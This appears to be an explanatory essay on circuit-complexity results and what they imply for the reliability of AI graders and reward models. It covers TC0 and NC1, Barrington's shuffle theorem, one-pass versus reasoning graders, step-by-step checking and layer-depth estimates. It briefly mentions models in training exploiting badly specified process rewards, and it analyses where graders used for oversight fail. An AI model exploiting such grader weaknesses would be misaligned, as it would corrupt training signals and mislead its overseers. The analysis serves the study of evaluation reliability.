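# Circuit-complexity limits and the reliability of AI graders

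## Graders, circuits and the question in dispute

AI developers increasingly use AI models to grade the work of other AI models. A model used this way, called a *grader*, reads a task and a piece of work, such as an answer or a proof, and outputs a verdict or a score. Researchers also call graders judges, verifiers or reward models, with small differences in meaning. Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, can compute in a single run through its layers. Some checking tasks appear to lie beyond those limits. The dispute is over what, if anything, this implies about how often a real grader is wrong.

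### What graders do

Engineers often use the word "grader" more broadly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing AI systems, uses it for test code and human reviewers as well as models. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. Human reviewers are slow and expensive. Models are useful where many answers could be acceptable, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human ones. The theorems about transformers apply only to graders that are models.

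The simplest use of a grader is to score finished answers, for instance on a benchmark. Graders are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader passes a wrong answer, training makes the model more likely to repeat it. OpenAI describes a setup in its developer documentation in which a separate model grades the outputs of the model being trained, although OpenAI is now retiring the graders it offered for this purpose.

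A grader may also score the steps of a solution as well as its final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates outcome rewards, which depend on the final answer, from process rewards, which add up scores for each step, based on the task and the steps so far. Process rewards show where a solution went wrong, but they are harder to collect, and a model in training can more easily exploit them if the designers specify them badly.

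### One pass or written reasoning

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a fixed stack of layers. A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one output token or one score. A *one-pass grader* gives its verdict after a single forward pass. A *reasoning grader* first writes out its working in ordinary text, called a chain of thought, and then gives its verdict. Each token in the chain of thought requires another forward pass, and the input to each pass includes everything the model has written so far.

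Many reward models are built to grade in one pass. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a single linear map turns the last layer's internal representation of the task and answer into a number. A general-purpose language model can also grade in one pass if its instructions forbid it to explain. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five models compared pairs of answers and had to reply with a single character, A or B. One version of the instructions told them to check factual support and compliance internally before choosing, but any checking had to happen within the pass that produced the character.

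The same model can grade an answer immediately or reason first. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested three small commercial models both ways, asking them whether an answer was correct. In one condition they had to reply yes or no immediately, and in the other they could use up to 256 tokens of step-by-step thinking first.

Reasoning graders look safer, but people use graders that don't reason mainly because they cost less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two models that return only probabilities over the permitted answers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models that reason first. The models marked essays, chatbot replies and similar work against written criteria. The reasoning models cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long, yet in 27 comparisons of accuracy, each of the two cheaper models was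 significantly worse at most six times. Graders that don't reason can also be better suited to training. Reinforcement learning needs a graded score, and many systems use the grader's probability for its preferred answer. Wang and colleagues report that these probabilities often collapse after the grader has reasoned, which makes them poor scores. One existing remedy is to remove the written reasoning.

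### Two kinds of error

A grader that delivers right-or-wrong verdicts can fail by passing a wrong answer or by failing a right one. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why one overall figure cannot replace the two. If a fraction θ of the answers are right, then

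share passed = θ × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − θ) × false acceptance rate.

In their example, a grader has a false acceptance rate of 0.3 and a false rejection rate of 0.1. It passes 60 per cent of answers when half are right, and 84 per cent when 90 per cent are right. It therefore overstates a model's accuracy when that accuracy is below 75 per cent and understates it when it is above. The grader's own accuracy also varies, from 88 per cent when 90 per cent of the answers are right to 72 per cent when 10 per cent are.

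Both rates also depend on which right and wrong answers the grader is given. A grader might catch nearly every error in a two-line calculation and miss most errors in a two-page one. *Reliability* therefore means a pair of error rates on a stated distribution of inputs, and a claim that a grader is "95 per cent reliable" has little content without that distribution.

In practice, false acceptances seem to be more common than false rejections. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as graders, 60 to 65 per cent of the three best graders' errors were wrong answers that they accepted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an experiment in which graders read an exchange between a proposer and a critic, found the same imbalance in every pairing of models. On puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from examples, at least 89 per cent of the false acceptances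 occurred because the grader adopted the proposer's rule and reran the proposer's examples but never tried the rule on the case that mattered. Because these graders skipped that check, their errors are no evidence that they were unable to do it. An error rate alone does not show whether a grader skipped a check or was unable to do it.

### Circuits and three classes of problem

The theorems use an older and simpler model of computation. A Boolean *circuit* is a network of gates without loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires, and the answer comes out at the other end. The circuit's *size* is its number of gates. Its *depth* is the number of gates on the longest path through the network, which is also the number of rounds the circuit needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length,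 so theorists study a *circuit family*, which has one circuit for each input length n, and ask how depth and size grow with n.

What a circuit can do at a given depth depends on its gates. The important kind here is the threshold gate. In the definition used in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022), it counts the ones among any number of inputs and compares the total with a fixed number k. One such gate with k = 51 can decide a majority vote among 101 people, and a vote among a million people still needs only one gate. Two-input gates can each merge only two wires, so a circuit of depth d built from them can depend on at most 2^d inputs, and a vote among a million people needs a depth of at least 20.

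*TC0* is the class of problems that threshold circuits solve with constant depth and polynomial size. Constant depth means that the same bound on depth holds for every input size n, and polynomial size means at most about n^s gates for some fixed exponent s. Majority vote is the simplest example. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists sorting, multiplication, division and the addition of n numbers as other problems in the class.

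*NC1* is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with polynomial size and a depth that grows like the logarithm of n. The standard example is finding the single rearrangement that has the same effect as n successive shuffles of a row of five cups. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. Eight shuffles take three rounds and a thousand take ten. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so combining two shuffles means looking up one of 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases, which adds the same small depth in every round.

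Two-input gates can simulate a threshold gate in logarithmic depth, so NC1 contains TC0. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 is strictly larger, and they expect the shuffling problem to be in NC1 but not in TC0. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) draws on David Barrington's 1989 theorem that composing shuffles of five objects is NC1-complete. Every other problem in NC1 converts into this one by a very simple translation, so a TC0 solution for five cups would put all of NC1 inside TC0. With four cups or fewer, the problem is in TC0.

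*P-complete* problems are the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, in the sense that every other problem in that class can be converted into them. The standard example is finding a circuit's output from its wiring diagram and input bits. One processor can do this easily by working through the gates in order. Adding more processors seems to help little, because most gates in a deep circuit depend on the outputs of earlier ones, and theorists believe that no method avoids this delay in general. A spreadsheet in which each cell depends on earlier cells has a similar structure.

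Nobody has proved these separations. It is still an open question even whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time (Kolaitis and Sengupta, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey, August 2026). The classes matter for graders because Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer is inside TC0, given a mild assumption about the precision of its arithmetic. If the usual beliefs about the classes are right, no transformer can correctly compose sequences of shuffles of every length in one pass.

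### The running example

A grader reads a log of n shuffles of five cups and a claimed final order, and must decide whether the claim is right. The starting order is A B C D E. Each line records one shuffle, which may be any of the 120 possible rearrangements. The log doesn't include the order of the cups between shuffles.

The effect of each step depends on the steps before it. Starting from the row A B C D E, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2, then those in positions 2 and 3, then those in 1 and 2 again gives C B A D E. Moving the middle swap to the end gives A C B D E instead. Both logs contain each swap the same number of times, so counting swaps is not enough to distinguish them.

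For circuits, judging a claim about the final order is only slightly easier than finding the order. If a circuit could judge every claim correctly, copies of it could run in parallel on all 120 possible claims, and the one accepted would be the answer. He and colleagues make the general point that a shallow checker for a bare conclusion would also give a shallow solver.

The cup game represents a large family of checks. Merrill and colleagues show that three other tasks contain the same problem: tracking pieces through a list of chess moves (written as pairs of squares), following the variables in a Python program, and keeping track of who holds which coin in a story. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) uses the cup game itself as a test, applying the same analysis to models that watch the shuffling on video.

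A grader's reliability is defined only relative to a distribution of shuffles and claims. A natural choice is to draw every shuffle at random and make the claimed order correct half the time and a random wrong order otherwise. A grader that accepts everything then has a false acceptance rate of 1, a false rejection rate of 0, and an accuracy of 50 per cent. If 95 per cent of the claims were correct, the same useless grader would have an accuracy of 95 per cent.

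### What a lower bound asserts

A lower bound in circuit complexity is a statement that circuits of some kind cannot solve a problem. For the cups, it has this form:

*For every depth d and every exponent s, there is a length N such that, for every n greater than N, every circuit of depth at most d with at most n^s gates gives the wrong verdict on at least one input of length n.*

This is an *asymptotic result*, a statement about all sufficiently large n. It sets limits on depth and size first because without them it would be false. As He and colleagues point out, a large enough circuit can handle any single length by using a lookup table that stores the right answer for every input. For logs of two shuffles, the table needs to store only 14,400 final orders.

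The length N depends on d and s. The theorem states that N exists but gives no way to find it. For a particular grader's depth and size, N could be 40 shuffles or 10^40, and the theorem would hold either way. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their results are asymptotic and that transformers may solve the same problems easily when n is small.

For lengths beyond N, the lower bound guarantees an error on "at least one input". There are 120^20, or about 4 × 10^41, different logs of twenty shuffles. If 20 is greater than N, the guarantee holds whether a circuit errs on just one of these logs, with one claimed order, or errs half the time. The lower bound therefore gives neither a specific length at which a circuit must err nor an error rate. It also doesn't determine whether the error is a false acceptance or a false rejection. Bounds on error rates exist for some distributions, but they need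 a further argument, known as average-case hardness.

The displayed statement is also slightly stronger than the usual conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. That conjecture implies errors at infinitely many input lengths, but there could still be lengths between them with no errors. He and colleagues assume errors at all large n, mainly because this version is easier to work with.

### Three objections and a warning

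Sceptics doubt that such theorems have much to do with real graders, partly because of scale. A modern grader may have billions of weights and read only a few thousand tokens, so it may be large enough to handle every input it will ever receive. On this view the length N exists, but it is far longer than any document anyone will ask a model to grade.

Another objection is that the theorems guarantee a failure on some possible input, but not necessarily on the logs, proofs and programs that people and models actually produce. The hard cases may be so rare or contrived that they don't noticeably change the error rate.

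Graders may rely on heuristics, such as detecting an implausible final answer or a familiar type of mistake, without carrying out the computation that the theorem shows they cannot do. If these heuristics are good enough, a limit on exact computation does not usefully limit their accuracy.

Merrill and Sabharwal, by contrast, describe a parallelism tradeoff in which any architecture as parallel as the transformer will probably share its limits, because the parallelism that makes it efficient to train at scale also keeps its computation shallow. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) extends this concern to practical tasks such as sequential decision-making and question answering. Applied to graders, the argument implies that a check with enough dependent steps will need more sequential computation than a fixed stack of layers can perform, and that further training will not let a one-pass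 grader complete it.

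## Why a one-pass grader is a shallow circuit and which checks that rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal showed how to turn any transformer, whatever its weights, into a family of threshold circuits of polynomial size that gives the same outputs. The depth of these circuits depends on the number of layers but not on the length of the input. If threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size cannot do a task, a transformer cannot do it in one forward pass, so more training will not enable a one-pass grader to do it.

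### The simulation theorem

The proof assumes a transformer with a fixed number of layers, d, that can read inputs of any length n. Kolaitis and Sengupta compare this to a finite automaton, whose rules stay the same however long the string is. Real models have a maximum input length, for instance 256,000 tokens. The proof also assumes that the vector the network holds for each token fits into c log n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to record a token's position or point to a few other positions, but not to store the whole input in one vector.

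The circuit stays small because each vector is assumed to hold only O(log n) bits. A string of c log₂ n bits has only n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table of polynomial size. With n = 1,000 and c = 2, the table has about a million rows. If the vectors could hold n bits, the table would need 2^n rows. A table has depth three, with NOT gates first, then an AND gate for each possible string, then an OR gate for each output bit.

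The circuit starts with one table per token, which converts the token and its position into a vector. In each layer, attention heads then update every token's vector with a weighted sum of the vectors of all the tokens. For one head and one token i, the circuit does this in four stages:

1. A table compares token i's vector with token j's and outputs a similarity score. Copies of the table do this for every j at once (depth 3).
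2. Threshold gates add up the n scores (depth d⊕, a constant).
3. Another table divides each score by the total and multiplies token j's vector by the result, again for every j at once (depth 3).
4. Threshold gates add up the n weighted vectors (depth d⊕).

A last table, also of depth three, combines the outputs of the heads with token i's old vector. This covers the rest of the layer, including its feedforward network. Stacking d layers gives

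circuit depth = 3 + (9 + 2d⊕) × d.

The input length n does not appear in the formula, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but no deeper. A model with 100 layers becomes a circuit of depth 903 + 200d⊕ whether the input has ten tokens or ten million.

Only the additions need threshold gates. A circuit can count the ones in a column of n bits with n parallel gates that test for at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The count is the largest number whose test succeeds. This reduces the sum of n short numbers to a sum of a few column counts, which a constant-depth circuit can also compute.

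Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that one small program can print the circuit for any input length n. Theorists call a circuit family with this property *uniform*. Without this condition, a family could use an unrelated circuit at each length, and some non-uniform families solve problems that no algorithm can solve. A transformer uses the same weights at every length, so a uniform family is the fairer comparison.

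### What the precision of the arithmetic changes

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the theorem from low-precision networks to networks whose numbers have polynomially many bits, for example n³. Lookup tables for numbers this long would be exponentially large, so Chiang's circuits do the arithmetic directly. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and divide such numbers, and can even multiply n of them together. They can also approximate the exponential function in attention by summing the first terms of its power series.

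Adding n floating-point numbers of very different sizes takes more care. Chiang's circuit groups numbers of similar size into blocks and adds up each block exactly. The largest block sum determines the answer unless it falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In that case, the sign of the next block sum determines which way to round.

Chiang also proved that a TC0 circuit can approximate the output of a transformer with exact real-number arithmetic to within 2^(−p(n)), for any polynomial p. A grader with exact arithmetic is therefore still in TC0, unless its scores come closer than that to the accept/reject threshold.

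Lower precision makes the limit tighter. If every number has a constant number of bits and the network rounds after every operation, one forward pass is in *AC0*, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. He et al. cite Li et al. (2024) for this result. Rounding interferes with counting. A common 16-bit format keeps 11 significant bits, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and a running count of ones stops there.

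Theorists have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that AC0 circuits cannot compute whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Checking a shuffle log can require the same computation. If each line either swaps the first two cups or leaves the row alone, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. So no one-pass grader with constant precision is right about every log. This holds for five cups as well as two, because five-cup logs include those that only swap the first two cups.

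It is a matter of judgement which setting fits a real grader. Hardware uses a fixed number of bits, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that this is more restrictive than a precision that grows with the input, though they add that the fixed number could be large. For an input of 2,048 tokens, for example, log₂ n is 11, while common number formats have 16 or 32 bits. Rounding conventions also differ. Chiang assumes that the network adds n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Most of the literature uses logarithmic precision, where counting swaps is easy, so the evidence against one-pass graders has to come from a harder problem.

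### Barrington's theorem

That problem comes from Barrington's theorem, which shows that a list of five-cup shuffles can imitate any formula built from AND, OR and NOT. If the formula has logarithmic depth, the list has only polynomial length.

In the proof, a shuffle that leaves the row alone stands for 0, and one that moves all five cups around a single cycle stands for 1. To compute the AND of two bits, represented by shuffles P and Q, we perform P, then Q, then undo P, then undo Q. If P leaves the row alone, only Q and its undoing remain, and they cancel, so the result is 0. The same happens if Q leaves the row alone.

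If both shuffles are cycles, the result depends on which cycles they are. Let P move the cup in position 1 to position 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let Q move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. Performing P, then Q, then undoing P, then undoing Q moves 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. The result is again a single cycle through all five cups, so it stands for 1. One extra fixed shuffle swaps 0 and 1, which gives NOT, and AND and NOT together give OR.

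Each level of AND multiplies the length of the log by at most four, so a formula with k levels needs at most 4^k shuffles. That is n² when k is log₂ n, and still a fixed power of n when k is any constant multiple of log n. Because the log stays this short, a TC0 circuit for the cup game would give a TC0 circuit for every problem in NC1.

The trick fails with four cups, because nesting the pattern "P, Q, undo P, undo Q" three levels deep always returns the row to its starting order, whatever the shuffles are. With five cups, the pattern can still change the order however deeply it is nested, even if we use only the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. Mathematicians call this set A5 and the full set of 120 shuffles S5, and the theorem holds for both.

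Suppose a one-pass grader with a fixed number of layers correctly judged every claim about every shuffle log. By the simulation theorem, a TC0 circuit could do the same, and 120 copies of that circuit would find the final order. Barrington's theorem would then imply that TC0 contains all of NC1. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no such grader exists.

The same reasoning applies to some less artificial checks. Chiang's example is checking a logical formula with no variables, such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check in one pass that the brackets match, so a one-pass grader could judge the syntax of such formulas perfectly at every length. Deciding whether a formula is true is NC1-complete, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, no one-pass grader could do it perfectly at every length.

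Merrill and Sabharwal list several even harder checks that are P-complete, including whether a given grammar can generate a given string and whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" is consistent. A one-pass grader can't do these checks if TC0 ≠ P. That assumption is safer than TC0 ≠ NC1, because TC0 ≠ NC1 implies it and it could be true even if TC0 and NC1 were equal.

### Is the assumption still unproved?

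AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but TC0 ≠ NC1 does not seem to be one of them. He et al. still listed it as open in September. OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October, and Lance Fortnow picked out the main results for complexity theory in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a faster method for multiplying matrices and a proof that randomness adds nothing to computation with very little memory, but none of them separates TC0 from NC1.

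In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers. It implies that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the *permanent* of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that these circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so the theorem does not imply the corresponding Boolean statement. He adds that it gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

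OpenAI also proved a lower bound that does apply to general Boolean circuits. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) translated it into a computer-checked statement about ordinary two-input gates. To decide whether a list contains a repeated entry, a circuit needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, where η is some positive number that the proof does not determine. Researchers had tried for decades to get beyond bounds proportional to n. The result changes little for graders because it limits a circuit's size, not its depth. A shallow circuit with wide gates can find a repeat by comparing all the pairs in the list at once.

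The best-known open question in complexity theory is whether P = NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Experts disagree about how soon a proof that P ≠ NP will come. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, written after the November results, feels that such a proof "is not far". Even that proof would not settle whether TC0 = NC1, the question that matters for shuffle logs, because both classes lie inside P and could be equal whether or not P = NP.

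Some limits on one-pass graders don't depend on any conjecture. One is the AC0 result for constant precision. Another follows from two theorems: Merrill and Sabharwal cite Eric Allender's 1999 proof that the permanent lies outside TC0 under a strict form of uniformity, and Chiang later showed that transformers satisfy that form. So no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute the permanent of every matrix, even if it uses a separate forward pass for each digit. But the permanent is far harder than the cup game, so this result doesn't show that one-pass graders can't check shuffle logs.

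A proof that TC0 = NC1 would remove the theoretical case against one-pass graders on shuffle logs, but it would not show that a transformer can judge those logs. Every transformer is a shallow circuit by the simulation theorem, but the converse is only partly known. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed transformers that can run any threshold circuit of a given depth if the prompt describes the circuit gate by gate. They left open whether transformers can solve every TC0 problem without such a description.

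### When the grader sees only a conclusion

The 120-copy construction works for any question with a limited number of possible answers. If there are m possible answers and exactly one is right, a solver can run m copies of the grader in parallel, each on a different answer. For each output bit, an OR gate then combines the results from the copies whose answer has a 1 in that position. If the grader has depth D, the solver has depth D + 1 and is about m times as large. As long as m grows no faster than a power of n, a shallow grader gives a shallow solver, so judging the bare answer takes as much serial work as finding it.

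Many of the questions people ask graders to check have few possible answers. Yes-or-no questions have two, multiple-choice questions perhaps five, and a competition problem whose answer is a whole number below 1,000 has a thousand. On these questions, a grader that sees only the final answer still has to do the serial part of the problem itself.

However, this argument assumes a perfect checker. A grader that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of incorrect final orders would pass, on average, 1.19 of the 119 wrong orders for a log, along with the right one. Running it on every candidate would usually leave a short list rather than a single answer. A grader with low error rates is therefore not necessarily a good solver, and the theorem cannot rule it out without an argument about typical inputs.

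The argument also fails when there are exponentially many candidates, because the solver would need one copy of the checker for each. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many of those. But a grader given 300 names has only 44,850 pairs to check, and it can look them all up at once and join the results with a single AND gate.

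This gap also appears in problems that one processor can solve quickly, such as deciding whether a set of rules is consistent, which is P-complete. With 50 statements, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, ways to label them true or false. If the answer includes a labelling, a grader can test every rule against it in parallel. If the answer is only "consistent", one of two possible answers, checking it is as serial as solving the problem.

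Checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, even when there are many possible answers. A 50-digit answer has 10^50 possible values. But if the grader can also check claims such as "the third digit is 7", a shallow circuit can find the whole number by checking 500 claims in parallel, one for each possible digit in each position.

### When the work shows every step

A worked solution is also one of exponentially many candidates. There are 120^n possible records of the order of the cups after each of n shuffles. Given one of these records, the grader can check separately whether each shuffle turns the previous order into the next one. Each check is a lookup among 14,400 cases, and all n lookups can happen at once. One AND gate combines the results, so the circuit has the same depth for ten shuffles as for ten thousand.

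This check catches every wrong final order, because if the first order is right and the final one is wrong, at least one step must be wrong. The person or model that wrote the record has already done the serial work, so the grader only has to confirm it.

The same idea explains when a process reward model, which scores each step, can work in a single pass. According to He and colleagues, each step must follow, by a shallow computation, from the task and a bounded number of earlier steps. A proof can meet this condition even if its lines don't cite the lines they rely on. If each line follows from two earlier ones, a 200-line proof has at most 19,701 pairs to try for its last line and fewer for the others, and a circuit can try them all in parallel.

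Gaps in the record make checking hard again if they grow with the length of the log. If the record gives the order of the cups only after every tenth shuffle, each gap contains ten shuffles, which a grader can combine in pairs in four rounds, however long the log is. But if the record gives only the order at the halfway point, each gap contains n/2 shuffles, and no shallow grader can be right about every such record unless TC0 = NC1. The same would apply to a proof in which "it follows that" replaces a page of dependent calculations, if the calculations are of this serial kind.

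The length of a solution does not reliably show how hard it is to grade in one pass. A thousand-line solution needs only a shallow check if its steps are small, while a one-line answer to the same problem may need a deep one. Scoring each step does not remove this difficulty if the solution leaves out the steps that matter.

### Votes and repeated passes

Another possible remedy is to use more graders. He et al. prove a lemma that covers most of the simple ways to do this. They define a *constant-pass pipeline* as a procedure with a fixed number of stages, each of which runs one forward pass or some other shallow operation on the input and the earlier outputs. The pipeline's circuit joins the stages' circuits end to end, so its depth is the sum of their depths, which is still constant.

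The same framework covers random sampling. To sample a verdict from the model's probabilities, a circuit adds the probabilities up in order and picks the first token at which the running total passes a random number. Randomness also doesn't raise the best achievable accuracy on a given distribution of inputs, because the average over all random choices can't be better than the best single choice.

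A vote adds even less depth than a second pass. Suppose 1,001 one-pass graders, with different prompts or weights, each judge the same log and a majority decides. The circuit is about 1,001 times as large, but only one gate deeper than the deepest grader. The depth stays constant even if the number of graders grows with the input, for instance to n². Scoring twenty criteria in separate passes and adding up the results is also shallow, and so is having a second grader review the first one's verdict.

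A majority vote can improve accuracy by canceling out mistakes that the graders make independently. But the panel as a whole is still a TC0 circuit, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, there are logs on which the majority is wrong.

The lemma does not cover a procedure whose number of successive stages grows with the input. A team of one-pass graders could judge a shuffle log by the pairwise method that puts the problem in NC1, writing down the results after each round. A million shuffles would take twenty rounds. This uses the same graders as a vote, but each round works from the results of the previous one. Dividing the log into a fixed number of sections, with one grader for each, would not be enough, because each section would get longer as the log grew.

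### How far the warnings go beyond the theorem

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that the limit extends from transformers to every equally parallel architecture, an idea they call the parallelism tradeoff. The theorem depends on details of the transformer, and nobody has proved a version for every network that is efficient to train at scale. They also suggest, without evidence, that the restriction may help networks learn by narrowing what they can represent.

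*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* claims more broadly that for many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, progress requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computation. It counts a problem as parallel if threshold circuits of polynomial size can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of log n, which is a much looser limit than the one on a single forward pass. The cup game is parallel by this definition because it takes only about log n rounds. A one-pass grader can therefore fail on problems that the paper classifies as parallel.

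Under the hypothesis, four kinds of problem are inherently serial: cellular automata, the mechanics of many interacting bodies, sequential decision problems and mathematical question answering. The evidence for them differs. Rule 110, a cellular automaton in which eight simple rules update a row of cells, can carry out any computation, and predicting its later rows appears to require going through the earlier ones. The argument for mechanics is that colliding billiard balls can also imitate any computer. This shows that some arrangements of balls are hard to predict, but few physics answers that a grader checks will involve such an arrangement. Mathematical questions vary so much that we can infer little about a particular exam from a result about the general case.

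The paper concedes that a problem can be serial in general even though a parallel method handles most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate parallel solution may be accurate enough. It also suggests changing the task where possible, since a coarser question can be much easier than the exact one. For example, there is a fast method for testing whether a number is prime, but no known fast method for finding its factors.

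Its discussion of video makes the same point as the written record of the cups. If a model keeps a full description of the scene, including objects that have moved out of view, predicting the next moment takes one small step. If it loses track of a hidden object, it has to replay everything that has happened since it last knew where the object was. Similarly, a grader reading a list of an AI agent's actions can check them one by one if the list records the state of the files after each action. If the list records only the commands, the grader has to work out the state itself, and in one pass it has only a fixed number of layers to do so.

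## Whether the limit is reached at real input lengths

The lower bound for the cup game guarantees an error only on logs longer than some unknown length N. Sceptics expect N to be far longer than anything a grader will read, because graders are large. They have a good case for the cup game, although it depends on the number of layers in a grader, not the number of weights. The case is weaker for checks whose steps nobody knows how to combine.

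### How far a few dozen layers reach

Combining n shuffles in neighbouring pairs takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so 1,024 shuffles need 10 rounds and a million need 20. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from 2024, has 80 layers. If each layer could complete one round, a quarter of them would be enough for a million shuffles.

A large model could also use bigger lookup tables to combine more shuffles at once. Combining three instead of two cuts the rounds for 1,024 shuffles from 10 to 7, but the table needs 120³ = 1,728,000 entries instead of 14,400. Each further shuffle makes the table 120 times as large, so increasing the model's size soon does little to reduce the number of rounds.

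In a transformer, one round takes more than one layer. Each token has to work out which other token to combine with, fetch that token's shuffle and look up the result. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, counted the layers. They proved that a transformer with

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

(where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up) can answer any yes-or-no question about n tokens that a machine with a fixed number of states could answer by reading them once from left to right. The cup game qualifies because the cups are always in one of 120 orders. The paper also describes a version that uses the same weights at every length and repeats a block of eight layers once per round.

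The formula also gives the length that a model of a given depth could handle. Merrill and Sabharwal put it at 107 tokens for a model with 32 layers and about 440,000 for one with 80. These estimates leave out the rounding, which lowers them to 64 tokens for 32 layers and 262,144 for 80. A 65th token, for example, requires a seventh round and therefore 33 layers. With or without rounding, every four extra layers double the length.

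If each shuffle takes up one token, a lower bound on 80-layer transformers cannot apply below about a quarter of a million shuffles. This result assumes a slightly idealised transformer, in which each attention head divides its attention equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. It shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers on the task. They used the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce, and 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. At each position the model had to output the combined effect of all the shuffles so far. They recorded the last position at which accuracy was still at least 95 per cent, and kept the best of several training runs. For models with 6 to 24 layers, the results fitted the formula

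layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8.

According to this formula, 6 layers reach about 23 shuffles and 24 layers about 310. The theoretical construction guarantees only 16 shuffles for 24 layers, so training produced a better solution than the construction.

Making the layers wider helped much less than adding layers. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors with about 2^148 entries to reach 1,024 shuffles. A grader's billions of weights are therefore weak evidence that it can handle long logs, and its number of layers is better evidence. But these models were trained only on shuffles, and a general-purpose grader may use the same depth much less effectively.

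The doubling trick also works for chains of implications. Suppose a grader must decide from a list of statements of the form "if A, then B" whether a given conclusion follows from a given premise. It can first note which statements are one implication apart, then which are at most two apart, then four, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that 2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough for n statements. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 128 statements and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion.

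The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the construction stores its intermediate results in n³ blank tokens added to the input. That is 2.1 million tokens for 128 statements and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, the construction could handle only 63 statements, however many layers the model had, so it reaches the token limit long before the depth limit. Other constructions may need less space.

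### A lower bound that needs no conjecture

The cup game's lower bound depends on the unproved belief that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a bound without that assumption and, unlike the cup game's bound, gives a formula for the input length at which it takes effect.

The task is a chain of L lookup tables. The entry found in one table, together with part of a question, determines which row to look up in the next. The prompt lists the tables from last to first and ends with the question. In a *decoder-only* transformer, the usual design for language models, the processing of each token can use information only from that token and earlier ones. The model therefore processes the last table's tokens without information about which row will matter.

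Let H be the number of attention heads in each layer, d the number of entries in each head's vectors, and p the number of bits per entry. The theorem states that a transformer with L layers cannot solve every chain of L tables in a prompt of n tokens if

H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

One more layer makes the task easy, even for a very narrow model. If every token could attend to every other, a number of layers proportional to log L would be enough, so the difficulty comes partly from each token attending only to earlier ones.

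To find the length at which failure is certain, we raise both sides to the power 2^(4L), which gives n ≥ (H × d × p)^(2^(4L)). Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did this for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers. It has 28 heads with 128 entries each, at 16 bits per entry, so H × d × p = 57,344. The exponent is 2^112, or about 5.19 × 10^33, and 57,344 is about 10^4.76. Multiplying 4.76 by 5.19 × 10^33 gives

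n ≥ 10^(2.47 × 10^34), or about 10^(10^34.4) tokens.

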